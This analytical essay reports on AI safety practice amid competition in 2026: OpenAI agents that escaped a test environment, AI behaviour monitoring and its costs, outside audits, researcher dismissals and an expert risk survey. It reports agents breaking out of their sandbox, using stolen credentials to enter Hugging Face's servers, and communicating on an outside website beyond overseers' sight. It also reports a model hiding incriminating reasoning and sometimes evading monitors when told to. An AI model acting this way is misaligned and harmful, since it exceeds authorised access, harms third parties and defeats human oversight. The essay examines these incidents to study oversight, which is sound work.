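In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. The attack exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which the company described the next month in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

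OpenAI first paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that reached the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also added detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work.

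These protections were expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. That is close to the overhead of Anthropic's original filters.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's framework, and that it would delay development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

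The pause is good evidence that a developer can accept a delay while its rivals continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that four days before OpenAI announced the training pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its planned safeguards. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI's restraint was limited. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have released it.

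Competition for staff may even have encouraged the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Heidecke, who had defended the company's testing in 2025. Freedman was judging what would have happened, but his view is consistent with Amodei's claim that safety practices help a company recruit.

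The missing monitoring differs from Uber's second operator because OpenAI had never applied it to every run. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is true, the company had reason to extend its monitoring before the attack. It did so only afterwards, just as Uber restored its layers only after a death.

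### A safeguard that weakened as another grew

OpenAI released Astra with more monitoring, but the model was also harder to monitor. OpenAI checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It reported in the system card that Astra controlled this reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and included incriminating information in it less often. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

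Blumenthal accuses OpenAI of putting performance and profit ahead of safety by making technical changes that could hide more of a model's reasoning. OpenAI says that keeping the reasoning readable is a core goal of its research. A model may also become harder to monitor simply because it is more capable and needs to write down less of its reasoning. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that the ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Pachocki didn't attribute the trend to a decision to save money or beat a rival.

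OpenAI replaced some of what it had lost by extending monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every outside use of Astra that involved tools. The internal version of this monitoring examines the model's actions and internal activity as well as its available reasoning, so less informative reasoning would weaken it without disabling it. OpenAI's results don't establish whether the whole system became safer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Undetected misbehaviour could explain some of that drop, although OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better aligned.

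Staff changes are another possible sign of weaker protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the preparedness team as the third safety group the company has broken up, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. The article cautions that the order of events does not prove a connection. Spreading specialists among product teams could strengthen their influence or leave nobody responsible for the overall risk. To tell which had happened, outsiders would need to know who now does the assessments and whether that person can delay a release.

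### How much outside investigators could see

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what its agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at the company's premises for a total of six days. Two are from METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

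It is unclear whether the investigators saw enough, even though they had permission to publish. Blumenthal's letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms of the audit and supplied data on only one week of the operation. Wijk and colleagues list dates spanning 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. Both accounts could be correct if the investigators had full data for one week and more limited information about the rest, but neither source explains the difference.

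The limits mattered because the agents had been active elsewhere. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. According to Blumenthal, these researchers believe OpenAI knew about the site by June. In his letter, he asked OpenAI whether it had told the investigators. If it hadn't, they could have described everything they saw accurately and still understated how far the problem had spread. The letter is a politician's case for mandatory audits and contains questions as well as findings, so it can't establish that OpenAI deliberately withheld anything.

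Other outside reviews in 2026 had wider access than the short tests that preceded earlier releases. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Assessing rivals together reduces the disadvantage a company would face if it exposed its weaknesses alone. But participation was voluntary, so a company that feared the result could have declined.

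### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR assessed that claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and only secondarily on safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

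Limited capability is a weak substitute for safety layers because the protection it gives shrinks as models become more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to carry out a catastrophic plan, and that monitoring stops half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. An attempt then has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the next model has a 20% chance of being able to carry out the plan and monitoring is equally effective, the risk rises to 10%. Competition to build more capable models can therefore increase the danger even if every safeguard stays in place, and an inspector who only counted safeguards would not detect the increase.

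METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators access to confidential material, since even a careful reader of the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. However, METR described the monitoring at one point in time and did not compare it with an earlier system or attribute its faults to competition, so the findings are not evidence that Anthropic had weakened its monitoring.

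### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI first said they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not disclose what the information was.

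The researchers dispute that account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

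OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It repeated that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies and said its work required a high degree of trust.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a researcher may share something to help an evaluator and still break a rule about how to share it. Developers have legitimate reasons for such rules, since details of a model's design or weaknesses could help rivals or attackers. To judge whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and how the company had treated other staff who shared similar material, none of which is public.

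The dispute doesn't show that competition caused the dismissals. Balesni's phrase about corporate interests could refer to rivals, lawsuits, the company's reputation or its planned share sale. METR had already published its account of the attack in August, so the dismissals didn't prevent its publication.

Even if OpenAI acted properly, the dismissals could make outside testing less effective. An evaluator who doesn't know a company's systems relies on staff to explain which records exist and which questions to ask. If employees think being too helpful could end their careers, they may send every question through lawyers or answer only what the evaluator asks. The researchers said they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement. They have an interest in that conclusion, and nobody has published a survey of the staff who remain. OpenAI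 could reduce the problem by telling employees exactly what they may share with an approved evaluator and letting the evaluator report any refusal.

### What 272 experts expected

Insiders and release records provide evidence about individual companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader judgement of the danger, based on a survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. The survey covered 24 risks over three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own.

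One risk was "competitive dynamics", which the study defined as a race in which AI developers or states rapidly build and deploy systems for strategic or economic advantage, increasing the risk that they release unsafe ones. Experts rated the severity of its likely harm over the next five years at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put its chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% on average (95% confidence interval: 12.0% to 21.6%), assuming that companies and governments took no additional measures against AI risks.

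When the experts assumed that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, the average fell to 7%. The average for dangerous capabilities fell proportionally less, from 21.5% to 12%. The experts may have thought that rules binding every developer would work well against a race, as many of the mathematical models imply. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so one expert might have imagined voluntary testing and another an international treaty.

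These numbers don't measure how often competition leads firms to weaken safeguards. The definition includes the claim that a race increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the experts estimated the harm from that process, not whether it occurs. The risks also overlap, since a race could lead a developer to release a model with dangerous capabilities that someone then uses in a cyberattack. Adding the three percentages would count the same catastrophe more than once.

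The threshold for catastrophe was also uneven. An event qualified if it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, among other criteria. Those two figures are equivalent only if each death is valued at $100,000. An expert thinking mainly about financial damage could give a high probability without expecting anything close to a million deaths.

The choice of experts may also have raised the rating. Participants estimated severity only for risks in their own field, and people who study AI races may do so because they already consider them dangerous. Many of the study's authors took part as experts, and one author, The Anh Han, developed some of the evolutionary race models, so the survey is not fully independent of that research. When all participants chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics were not among the top five.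 Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%.

No one, including the experts, could observe the same developer with and without rivals, but developers' internal schedules could partly substitute for that comparison. An auditor could record how much testing a company planned for each model, how much it completed, and whether it changed the plan soon after a rival announced a release. If cuts to testing repeatedly followed such announcements and were rare at other times, competition would be a likely cause. The auditor would also need to check whether the company had replaced the lost days with equally good automated tests, and whether it lengthened testing again when its lead grew.
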